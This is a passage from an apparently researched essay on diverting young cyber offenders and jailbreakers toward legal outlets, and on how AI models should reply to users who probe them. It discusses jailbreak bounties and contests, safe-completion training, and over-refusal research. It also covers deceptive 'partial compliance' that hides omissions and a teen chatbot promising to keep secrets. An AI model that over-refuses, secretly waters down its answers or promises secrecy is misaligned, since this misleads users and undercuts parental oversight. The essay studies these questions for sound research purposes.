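When asked about their motives, 13 people said they did it for fun, 12 for the challenge and 10 to improve their skills. They could choose several reasons, and two people didn't answer. Eight wanted to prove themselves to others, five wanted revenge, three wanted to belong and only two wanted money. One person wrote that they had felt "worthless and depressed and lonely", and a careers talk alone is unlikely to change such feelings.

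The researchers asked how often people had done each of 14 things, such as using booters or cheating in games, before and after the police contacted them. Each activity scored from 0 (never) to 4 (daily). The average total fell from 6.9 before the contact to less than 1 afterwards, a statistically significant change. Nobody's score rose, and 14 of the 20 people who answered the question about the period after the contact reported none of these activities.

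Workshops made no significant difference to how much people offended afterwards. The average offending score fell from 10.8 to 0.5 among the 12 people who had attended one, and from 2.6 to 0.6 among the other 11. One person with a score of 37 accounts for much of the first group's larger fall. Bada and colleagues call the second group a control group, but everyone in it had also been in contact with the police. The comparison can show, at most, whether a workshop adds anything to a visit or letter, not whether either is better than leaving people alone.

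About half of the respondents (12) said the contact had made them feel more likely to be caught if they offended. But those who thought detection was likely, or the consequences severe, did not report significantly less offending than the others. Bada and colleagues conclude that neither belief seems to have deterred this group. However, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. With fewer than 20 people, only a correlation of nearly 0.5 or more would be statistically significant, and most of these people had stopped offending anyway, which left little variation in offending to explain.

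The respondents' own explanations were mixed. Ten gave reasons connected with the police contact, mostly that they had learned their activities were illegal or harmful. Six gave other reasons, such as growing up or giving up a game. One had stopped before the police arrived, saying "they took a while to show up (years after)".

After the workshops, two people entered "capture the flag" contests, in which players solve security puzzles. One started an apprenticeship, one got a full-time job and another took online security training. These are the results diversion is meant to achieve, though some of them might have happened without a workshop.

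### What the reoffending figures show

The National Crime Agency's 2022 assessment recorded nine known reoffenders among 188 people (4.8%). That low rate doesn't by itself show that the programme worked. If 95% of those people would have stopped without help, a programme with no effect would also have left about nine reoffenders.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), a newer and much larger analysis, has the same problem. It covers 1,041 people referred to the programme between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, police records showed that six of them (0.58%) had a proven computer-misuse offence after referral and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offence of any kind. The reoffending rate is therefore either about an eighth of the earlier figure or nearly three times as high, depending on which offences are counted.

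The agency compares the 0.58% with a survey in which 1.14% of British teenagers reported persistent cyber offending, and concludes that people in the programme reoffended at about half that rate. This comparison doesn't work, because the survey counted what teenagers admitted while the agency counted only what the police had proved. The agency acknowledges that the figures aren't like for like, yet calls the benchmark conservative. Even if the figures were comparable, the difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the agency's figure runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes 1.14%.

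For crime of all kinds, the agency compares a rate of 15.1% among its under-18s with 32.9% among young offenders nationally. The national figure is for people the police or courts have already dealt with for an offence, whereas someone can enter Cyber Choices without having committed one. The agency also has no central confirmation that some of the early referrals led to any help, so where necessary it assumed that officers had carried out the tasks they received.

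The agency says its analysis has no comparison group and can't show cause and effect. Bada and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns people to either a workshop or only a letter or visit. Such trials are possible with young offenders. For *The effects of a restorative justice programme (Halt) on educational outcomes*, Vooren, Rud and colleagues used an experiment that randomly assigned young Dutch offenders to a restorative justice programme, then followed them through education and criminal records.

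However, a trial of Cyber Choices would have to measure something more common than proven computer offences. Suppose the programme halved the rate of these offences from 1.2% to 0.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial would need roughly 4,000 people in each group, far more than the programme has received in seven years. If the programme halved the rate of all proven offences from 28% to 14%, about 130 people in each group would be enough. Anonymous surveys would also help, because they would pick up offences that the police don't know about.

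### Hack_Right

The Dutch programme Hack_Right takes people later, once they have a criminal case. It is for first-time offenders aged 12 to 23 and can replace a fine, community service or a suspended sentence, according to PortSwigger's *Intervention approach mirrors tactics used in the UK*. PortSwigger's *Scheme developed to steer young people away from computer-enabled crime* reports that most early participants had faced prosecution for hacking, phishing or knocking websites offline, often school websites.

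Participants go to an organisation, often a security company, where they learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on their offence. Unlike a police visit, this puts them in contact with people who do legal security work for a living. The experience depends heavily on which organisation they go to.

The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation of the programme's first 14 pilots, based on 28 interviews with participants, developers of the programme, referrers and the people who ran it. The content varied between participants, who tended to be more critical than the people running the programme. A journal article on the same pilots, *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers*, adds that researchers still know little about which causes of offending a programme for hackers should address.

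The evaluation covered how the programme was meant to work and how it worked in practice, but not whether it reduced reoffending. Early on, the Dutch authorities had no evidence of further crimes by participants, but they didn't treat this as proof of success. With only 14 participants, there could easily have been no evidence of further crimes even if the programme had no effect.

### Labelling and net-widening

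Diversion can also do harm, through labelling and net-widening. Labelling is when officials treat someone as an offender and, as a result, the person comes to see themselves as one or other people treat them differently. Net-widening is when a programme draws in people whom the authorities would otherwise have left alone. The two make each other worse, because labelling does the most damage to someone who had done little or nothing wrong.

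The Cambridge survey contains little sign of labelling. All 19 people who answered were satisfied with how the police had treated them, and 12 said their parents or guardians had been supportive. But people who felt humiliated by a police visit were probably less willing to answer a survey that the National Crime Agency had forwarded.

There is more reason to worry about net-widening. A quarter of the 1,041 people in the National Crime Agency's analysis were under 14 when they were referred. A few were under 10, too young to be prosecuted in England and Wales. The Cyber Prevent Team's *Know their digital world* (2026), a flyer for parents, lists hacking as a cyber-dependent crime along with "Cheating/Modding online games" and "Breaking IT rules", neither of which is necessarily a crime.

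On that definition, a pupil who gets a school's chatbot to swear could qualify for a police programme. Referring such pupils would be a mistake. It would also be impractical, since millions of people in the UK have tried jailbreaking and Cyber Choices received only 1,077 referrals in more than seven years. It makes more sense to refer a jailbreaker only when there are signs of a computer crime, such as an attack on a school network, and the jailbreaking then hardly matters to the decision.

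The best evidence on both problems comes from the other Dutch programme, a one-day police event for people aged 12 to 25 who like computers and tend to test limits. Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede (2024), in *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* ("Keeping young ICT talent on the right path"), studied three of these events. Young people completed 736 online assessments of their skills and risk. Organisers invited 403 people, and 97 came. Only about three in four of those invited had reached the threshold on the assessment. Organisers invited some low-risk people because they were highly skilled, and others who hadn't taken the assessment at all.

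The organisers tried to prevent labelling by advertising the event as one for talented people, without mentioning risk or offending. Andriessen and colleagues left the event's name out of their evaluation so that participants wouldn't find it in a search. Not mentioning the purpose may protect participants from stigma, but it means they agree to attend without knowing why the police want them there. Some speakers still treated the participants as cybercriminals. The researchers recommend moving the event to an organisation outside the justice system, with teachers leading the groups.

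### Bounties for jailbreaks

AI companies offer people a legal way to jailbreak models through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. The jailbreak must produce detailed answers to a set of dangerous biology questions. Applicants who are accepted get free access to a model for testing. An earlier round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000.

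OpenAI has a similar programme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April for the first jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience.

Most jailbreaks earn nothing. The public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws, over three times its reward for a universal jailbreak (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

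These priorities make sense for the companies, since a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon matters far more than one that produces an obscene poem. But they leave out nearly everything hobbyists do. Someone who enjoys getting a chatbot to write an absurd fight scene may not want to spend weeks asking it about pathogens.

Even for people who want money, the bounties are risky. Someone with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 after 100 hours of work would earn $10 an hour on average, but most likely nothing. Selling criminals access may look like steadier income. A service that charged $35 a month, the lowest forum price for Luciferus, would bring in $42,000 a year from 100 subscribers. Participants also have to trust the company to judge their work fairly. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that outsiders can't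 see which reports OpenAI accepts or why.

Bounties also offer little public credit. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part but not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. The hackers in Holt's dissertation earned respect mainly by sharing useful information, which these agreements forbid.

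Companies have good reason to keep a dangerous jailbreak secret while it still works and less reason once they have fixed it, although the same method might work on another company's model. They could at least name the people who find serious jailbreaks, with their consent, and indicate roughly how difficult each one was to find. This would give participants some of the recognition they would get from posting a jailbreak, without helping anyone repeat it.

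Neither company gives a minimum age in its description of these programmes. But few 15-year-olds have a professional affiliation or relevant experience, and a company may hesitate to rely on a secrecy agreement with a minor, who can often get out of a contract. In practice, the bounties are probably for adults who already have some standing in the field. Companies have good reasons not to pay children to extract information about biological weapons, but as a result the bounties do little for the age group that Cyber Choices mostly serves.

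People who don't want to join a programme can still report what they find. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information. The company also accepts reports of jailbreaks that get past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, though its announcement mentions no payment. Reporting suits people who are worried about the technology, as many of the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed were, provided they believe the company will act.

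### Contests and vetted access

Contests suit more of the common motives. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest gives curious people a puzzle they are allowed to work on, and a public ranking gives recognition to those who want it. Contests can also set harmless goals, as HackAPrompt did, so teenagers could enter without being exposed to anything dangerous.

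Contests won't satisfy every curious jailbreaker, because the organisers choose the goals and many hobbyists want to follow their own ideas. A practice model that anyone could attack, with no prizes or secrecy agreement, might suit them better. It would also be cheap compared with a bounty. Some people, though, would lose interest once they had permission.

The third option is vetted access, which means giving trusted security researchers a model with fewer safeguards so that they don't have to jailbreak it to do their jobs. After Fable's return in the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it expected to block hacking, penetration testing and red teaming on that model until it could limit access to "known good actors". Vetted access would help professionals, whose legitimate requests can look just like an attacker's.

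It would help a beginner much less. A 16-year-old who wants to become a penetration tester has no employer to vouch for them, and may have a police caution that counts against them. If companies accept only people with established careers, the safeguards will block some of the people Cyber Choices encourages to learn security. Schools or programmes such as Hack_Right could vouch for beginners instead, perhaps so that they can get supervised access to practice systems rather than to an unrestricted model.

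These outlets are of little use to annoyed users, who only want an answer. They are also unlikely to attract people who want help with a crime, unless those people are only after money. Diversion therefore seems most promising for committed hobbyists, particularly those who already hope to do this work for a living, though they also need the least persuading.

### Could contests make things worse?

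A contest could also train people who would otherwise have lost interest. Prizes might keep them jailbreaking for longer, and during the contest they might meet more skilled jailbreakers and learn methods that they could use elsewhere.

Something like this could have happened at the Dutch events. Andriessen and colleagues saw participants help each other, but some also boasted about their criminal skills. One speaker demonstrated a hacking device without stressing that people should use it only with permission. The study didn't measure whether anyone behaved worse afterwards, but Bada and colleagues note that some programmes against other kinds of crime have increased offending in the long run.

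Even a small harmful effect could matter, because contests attract so many people who were never going to cause trouble. Suppose 1,000 people enter, of whom 50 would otherwise have gone on to do something harmful. If the contest diverts 10 of those 50 but leads 1% of the other 950 astray, the benefit and the harm roughly cancel out. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either effect.)

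Success in legal work doesn't keep everyone out of trouble, either. The Osaka teenager whom police accused of attacking an internet cafe chain had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. In Weulen Kranenbarg's Dutch records, having a job in IT made offenders more likely to commit computer crimes. *Hacker journeys* (Machande, Joinson and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with seven former hackers about how they got into and out of illegal hacking, but interviews with people who got out can't show how many others tried and failed.

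The risk is probably lower for jailbreaking contests than for hacking ones, because the skill is less useful to a criminal and developers can fix the weaknesses that entrants find. Those fixes are a good reason to hold contests even if the contests divert nobody. A contest meant mainly to keep teenagers out of crime would be harder to justify, especially if it recruited teenagers who had shown no interest in jailbreaking.

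An AI company could test diversion better than the police can. It could invite a random half of the users who repeatedly probe its models to a contest, then compare how many people in each half later sought help with something seriously harmful. A company with hundreds of millions of users should easily find the 4,000 people per group that Cyber Choices would not be able to. The company would also have to survey both groups, in case some people had moved to another model.

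## How should a model respond to a user who is probing it?

A company can watch its users for weeks before deciding whom to invite to a contest, but a model must reply within seconds, using only text. That text may include earlier conversations and what users say about themselves, but it doesn't include their motives. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can both ask what dose of a drug is fatal and say they are nurses.

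A series of attempts reveals a little more than a single question because it shows persistence, but an annoyed user can be as persistent as a criminal.

### Most of the users a detector flags are harmless

Suppose that 10,000 users probe a model and 50 of them intend serious harm. A detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Intend serious harm | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
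| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 flagged users, about 8%, intend harm. These numbers are invented, but most flagged users will be harmless whenever harmful users are rare. Here there are 199 harmless users for every harmful one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless users produces more false alarms than there are harmful users.

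The detector would have to flag no more than about 0.45% of harmless users for half of the flagged users to be harmful. The company could also wait for a second flag before acting, which would leave about 41 harmful users and 25 harmless ones if the two flags were independent. But they wouldn't be, because a crime novelist who sets off the detector in one chapter will probably set it off again in the next.

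The flag is still useful, since a flagged user is about 17 times as likely to intend harm as the average probing user. But the flagged group contains about 11 harmless users for each harmful one, so refusing all of them makes sense if helping one harmful user would do more than 11 times as much damage as refusing one harmless user. By that test, a model should clearly refuse to give flagged users instructions for spreading a pathogen, but it shouldn't refuse to write them a rude limerick. An accusation or a ban hurts a harmless user more than a refusal does, so it should require stronger evidence.

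Anthropic recommends similar reasoning in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The January 2026 version suggests imagining that many different people have sent the same message and choosing the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous, but it can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

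### Judging the answer instead of the user

If intent is hard to detect, a model can rely on it less. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives.

Older OpenAI models learned either to answer such a question fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a serious failure of this approach, in which o3 gave full technical details in reply to one request but refused another that asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words.

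OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The new method first gives the model examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. The model then practises on its own, and a grading system scores each reply for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the two multiplied together:

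r = h × s

A complete set of bomb instructions earns no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score s is 0. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might earn 0.1, while a refusal that suggests a licensed professional and offers to draft questions for them might earn 0.6 (both numbers are illustrative). The training therefore discourages flat refusals as well as dangerous answers.

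Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy is for the model to decline politely, even if it would give anyone else the same general information.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and running both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new method gave safer answers to ambiguous requests, slightly less safe answers to openly malicious requests about crime, and about equally safe answers to the rest. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old one's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

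Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is a better model in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be due to the new training.

The reviewers' grades are good evidence about the answers but not about how probing users react to them, because the reviewers hadn't sent the prompts and nobody recorded what the senders did next. The research on motives suggests that annoyed users would often get what they needed and stop. Hobbyists might see a general answer as a partial success and keep going. Someone who wants to do harm could try to combine several harmless answers into a dangerous one, which reviewers would miss if they graded each answer separately.

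### What the companies' rules say about probing

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026. Under its five core values, models should stay true to what people want, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and take care in their work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), doing as little harm as possible includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model does.

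In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and found that the most basic prohibitions and the order in which instructions take priority had barely changed. That order matters for probing users because, under an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user's message can't change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, even if the message makes a moral argument.

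Saying it's only a test shouldn't help the user either. Under a rule that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or evaluation. The rule makes sense because a model can't check whether a user is testing it, and an agent that deletes files in a "test" may be deleting somebody's work.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Probing often produces such cases. For example, a user who has reworded the same request four times may be correcting a misunderstanding or looking for a weakness, and the model can't tell which from general values alone.

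Published rules are also only goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such rules and found average adherence of 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's rules and 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's. Both models are old, and each company's own model judged the results, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

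### Flat refusals

A flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that", reveals almost nothing. But it gives an annoyed user no reason to stop, and it presents a hobbyist with an obvious challenge. If reactance is part of why people jailbreak models, a flat refusal should provoke it more than other responses would.

The most relevant experiment is in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 480 American adults eight requests, each with a motive to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants then read a reply the researchers had prepared and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

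Flat refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. An earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, which *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes, also found that brief denials frustrated people more than ones that informed or redirected them. So there is fairly good evidence that flat refusals annoy people, but there seems to be none on whether they make people try again.

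User ratings are a poor guide to what a model should do, because training a model only to please users would produce one that never refuses. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked full answers best even when they were imagining a malicious motive. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a 599-person experiment in which participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the made-up answers were less accurate than true ones.

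### Refusals with reasons

The case for giving reasons comes mainly from research on procedural justice. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people more readily accept decisions they dislike if they think the authority treated them fairly. Fair treatment usually means that the authority listens to them, applies its rules consistently, shows them respect and seems to mean well.

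A chatbot can do some of this by saying which rule applies, letting users explain what they need, and not lecturing them. Given the numbers above, a model that accused every flagged user of planning something harmful would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Companies could add a button for reporting mistaken refusals, but it would help only if someone read the reports. Consistency is harder, because a chatbot may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later.

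But most of the evidence on procedural justice concerns the police and the courts. One explanation for the effect is that when an official treats people with respect, they infer that their community values them. Users presumably don't infer this from a chatbot's courtesy, so the effect may be weaker.

Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred refusals with an explanation to those without one, particularly for transparency, though partial help produced a larger gain. Nahar and colleagues showed each participant 18 replies from a chatbot that never, occasionally or often refused, with or without a reason. Reasons made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones.

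In those refusals, the chatbot cited insufficient or conflicting information rather than safety, which gives users nobody to be angry with. A safety refusal might need an explanation more, or the explanation might sound more like an accusation. Still, good wording probably can't make up for refusing too often.

Explaining a bad rule doesn't make up for it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* mentions research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Giving users a polite reason for an absurd rule may irritate them more than giving no reason.

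When a model refuses a request, it should explain the rule but not how the company detects violations. The main objection to giving reasons is that they could help the user's next attempt. Naming the phrase that set off a filter, for example, would tell the user what to change. Saying "I don't give instructions for making weapons" would help much less, because anyone could guess that rule.

A model can't always explain why a request was refused. If a separate filter blocks the request, the model may have no information about why, and any reason it gives would be a guess. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI promises users transparency about the important rules and the reasons for them, but mostly through the published document, not in every refusal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it won't help with, so they can look elsewhere, but it doesn't have to say why.

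Letting users explain themselves creates a similar problem, since they can lie. For a request that could do only modest harm, the model can accept a plausible explanation, because a liar wouldn't gain much. For the most dangerous requests no explanation should change the answer, and the model should say so. Otherwise an honest researcher will waste an hour writing better explanations, and a hobbyist will conclude that a good enough story might work.

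### Help with the safe part

Partial help did best in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Yet the nine models they tested seldom offered it. Several of the reward models they examined, which score replies during training, ranked it last.

The researchers defined "partial compliance" as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't disclose that it leaves anything out, which creates what they call an "illusion of compliance". This conflicts with both companies' rules on honesty. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best.

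A model can be honest about what it is withholding and still help. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 says which details it won't provide, then suggests relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another way to do this, which is to keep the model's refusal but add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

An honest version of partial compliance may be less popular. The closest thing to it in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was redirection, in which the chatbot openly declined and offered related information, and people liked this less than the vague answers. Some of the advantage of partial compliance may therefore come from users not realizing that the chatbot had refused them. The experiment included only one reply per request, so it can't show how users react when they find out, and probing users are the most likely to notice.

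For most requests, the best default still seems to be for the model to help with the safe part and say openly that it is leaving the rest out. Many annoyed users need only the safe part anyway. A novelist whose character poisons somebody needs to know how the victim looks and how the detective works it out, but doesn't need the dose.

### Warnings and legal outlets

A model could also warn a persistent user that further attempts may lead the company to review the account. Deterrence theory predicts that this would work best on people who hadn't realized anyone might be watching. Nobody seems to have published a test of such warnings on users who probe models. The closest evidence comes from warnings shown to intruders on hacked computers. Those results are mixed, and most of the intruders may have been automated programs.

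The warning would have to be true, because hobbyists would soon discover if nothing happened after the third one, and would tell each other. A threat could also provoke defiance, especially in someone who had asked an innocent question, so a warning makes more sense after several attempts to get something seriously harmful than after one clumsy request.

The Model Spec describes a milder kind of warning. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model helps users consider consequences they might overlook, such as whether they will regret sending an angry email. This could suit impulsive users, such as someone who wants a cruel message about a classmate but may need only a moment to change their mind. It would probably help less with users who have a plan, because they have already thought about it. But the passage is about respecting people's own choices. If the message would seriously hurt the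 classmate, the model should decline to write it, whatever the user decides on reflection.

A model can point a user to a contest or a reporting form in one sentence. Research on motives suggests this would appeal to hobbyists and people worried about the technology, but there is no direct evidence either way. The model should probably do it only when users say they are testing it or are obviously trying one approach after another. The suggestion also has to fit what the user is trying to do. Most bounties exclude trivial jailbreaks, and a link to a biology bounty wouldn't help someone who wants a chatbot to swear.

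### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its chat app. The company meant this as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive conversations, after attempts to redirect the user had failed. It added the ability mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, not to deter users. It also told Claude not to end conversations when people might be at risk of harming themselves or others.

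Ending a conversation is a tiny penalty, because users can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message in the old one. It might still interrupt someone who has been trying for an hour and would have stopped at the next natural break, but a hobbyist might enjoy it as a victory. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published data on what users do afterwards.

If an ordinary user is probing the model, it seems better for the model to stop discussing the refused request than to end the conversation, because the user can then ask about something else.

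### Human review

A human reviewer can see information that a model may not have in a single conversation, such as earlier warnings or several accounts that share a payment card. Spending ten minutes on each of the 543 flagged users in the example would take about 90 hours, or two hours for each harmful user in the group. That is little time to spend if the harm is serious.

Human review is much less practical for a whole service. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users probed it in a given week and the detector flagged the same share of them, about 5.4%, there would be about 434,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, this would take about 1,800 full-time reviewers. Companies therefore have to save human review for the most dangerous subjects.

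Human review can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Some users tell chatbots about medical problems, affairs and abuse, and they could stop asking for help if they know that a stranger may read their conversations. Reviewers also have to guess at motives, although they have more evidence than the model does.

### Should a refusal be entertaining?

Some chatbots refuse with a joke, or in a different way each time. This could encourage hobbyists by making even failed attempts entertaining, though it may seem friendlier than repeating a stock sentence. About half of the jailbreakers in Grosse and Ebert's survey jailbroke models at least partly for entertainment.

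Psychologists have long known that unpredictable rewards keep people and animals trying for longer than predictable ones, which is part of the appeal of slot machines. A model that complies with one in 20 jailbreak attempts rewards users in much the same way. This suggests that refusals should be consistent and slightly dull. Nobody seems to have tested this on chatbots, and dull refusals will also bore the many users who weren't probing the model.

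A reasonable compromise is for the model to keep its refusal plain and the same each time, and put its effort into the help it offers. The user then gets something new only by asking for something else.

### Teenagers

Minors need different treatment, which requires identifying them first. In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to estimate whether a user is under 18, based on signals such as the account's age and when the person uses it. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie. The system adds another restriction that some adults may resent, and teenagers can still get around it by borrowing a parent's account.

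In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested it and judged it an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, the nonprofit's head of AI programs, told Futurism that the teen version "isn't actually acting that differently than the previous version of ChatGPT" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

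*ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit* (Leong, 2026) describes an audit in which testers sent over 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to teenagers, and child psychiatrists, paediatricians and safety experts assessed the replies. The system for alerting parents didn't work reliably in conversations about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. The chatbot also assured the supposed teenager several times that it would keep a secret.

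The test involved simulated teenagers in a crisis, so it doesn't show how the chatbot treats real teenagers who are testing its limits. But a model can't easily tell whether a teenager is in crisis or testing it. A 14-year-old who asks for dangerous dieting advice may want to see what the chatbot will do, or may have an eating disorder. Mistaking a crisis for a joke could lead to a death, which is far worse than the few awkward sentences that result from taking a joke seriously. The model should therefore respond to such a request as if it were sincere, even if the user says it's a test. It should also never promise secrecy, especially in a product that is supposed to alert parents.

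Alerts to parents make sense when a teenager's chats show signs of danger, but not whenever the teenager tries to make a chatbot swear. Alerts for such minor misbehavior would be net-widening at home, and would probably teach teenagers to use another chatbot. For ordinary probing, a brief reason for the refusal and a pointer to something legal, such as a beginners' security contest, seem more likely to help. This is a prediction from research on young hackers, and nobody has tested it.

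### A trial of different replies

An AI company could find out which replies work by running a randomized trial. It would assign adult users to one of four groups the first time the model declined one of their requests:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal that states the rule and the reason for it
- a refusal that also helps with the safe part of the request
- a refusal with a reason and a pointer to a legal outlet

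The company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a group, so that each person always gets the same style. The model must withhold the same things in every group, and only the rest of the reply should vary. The trial should leave out minors, self-harm and the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

The main outcome should be whether the user tries again within a week to get the refused content. Raters who don't know which group a user was in would have to decide what counts as trying again, because resending a prompt to correct a typo isn't a jailbreak attempt. The researchers should also record how often the attempts succeed and how harmful the output is, because a response style that halves the number of attempts would be no improvement if the remaining ones succeeded three times as often.

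Suppose 30% of users try again after a flat refusal, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27% in any of the other groups. It would need about 4,700 people per group, or 19,000 in total, after allowing for the three comparisons. A large company could probably recruit them in days, but it should follow them for longer, since Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that explanations may stop helping as refusals accumulate.

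Logs can't show why attempts fall, so the company should also ask a random sample of users in each group what they wanted, whether they thought the refusal was fair, and whether they tried another chatbot. Their answers about motive would also test the main prediction here, that reasons and partial help calm annoyed users but make little difference to hobbyists. Outside researchers should publish the results whatever they are, because a company has an interest in favoring the response style that keeps the most customers.

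Even a trial this large would teach researchers very little about dangerous users. If they were as rare as in the earlier example, about 95 of the 19,000 would be dangerous, or about 24 in each group, and nobody would know which ones. A reply that reduces jailbreaking overall could make them more persistent without the researchers noticing. The results could therefore help a company decide how to word a refusal, but not which requests to refuse.
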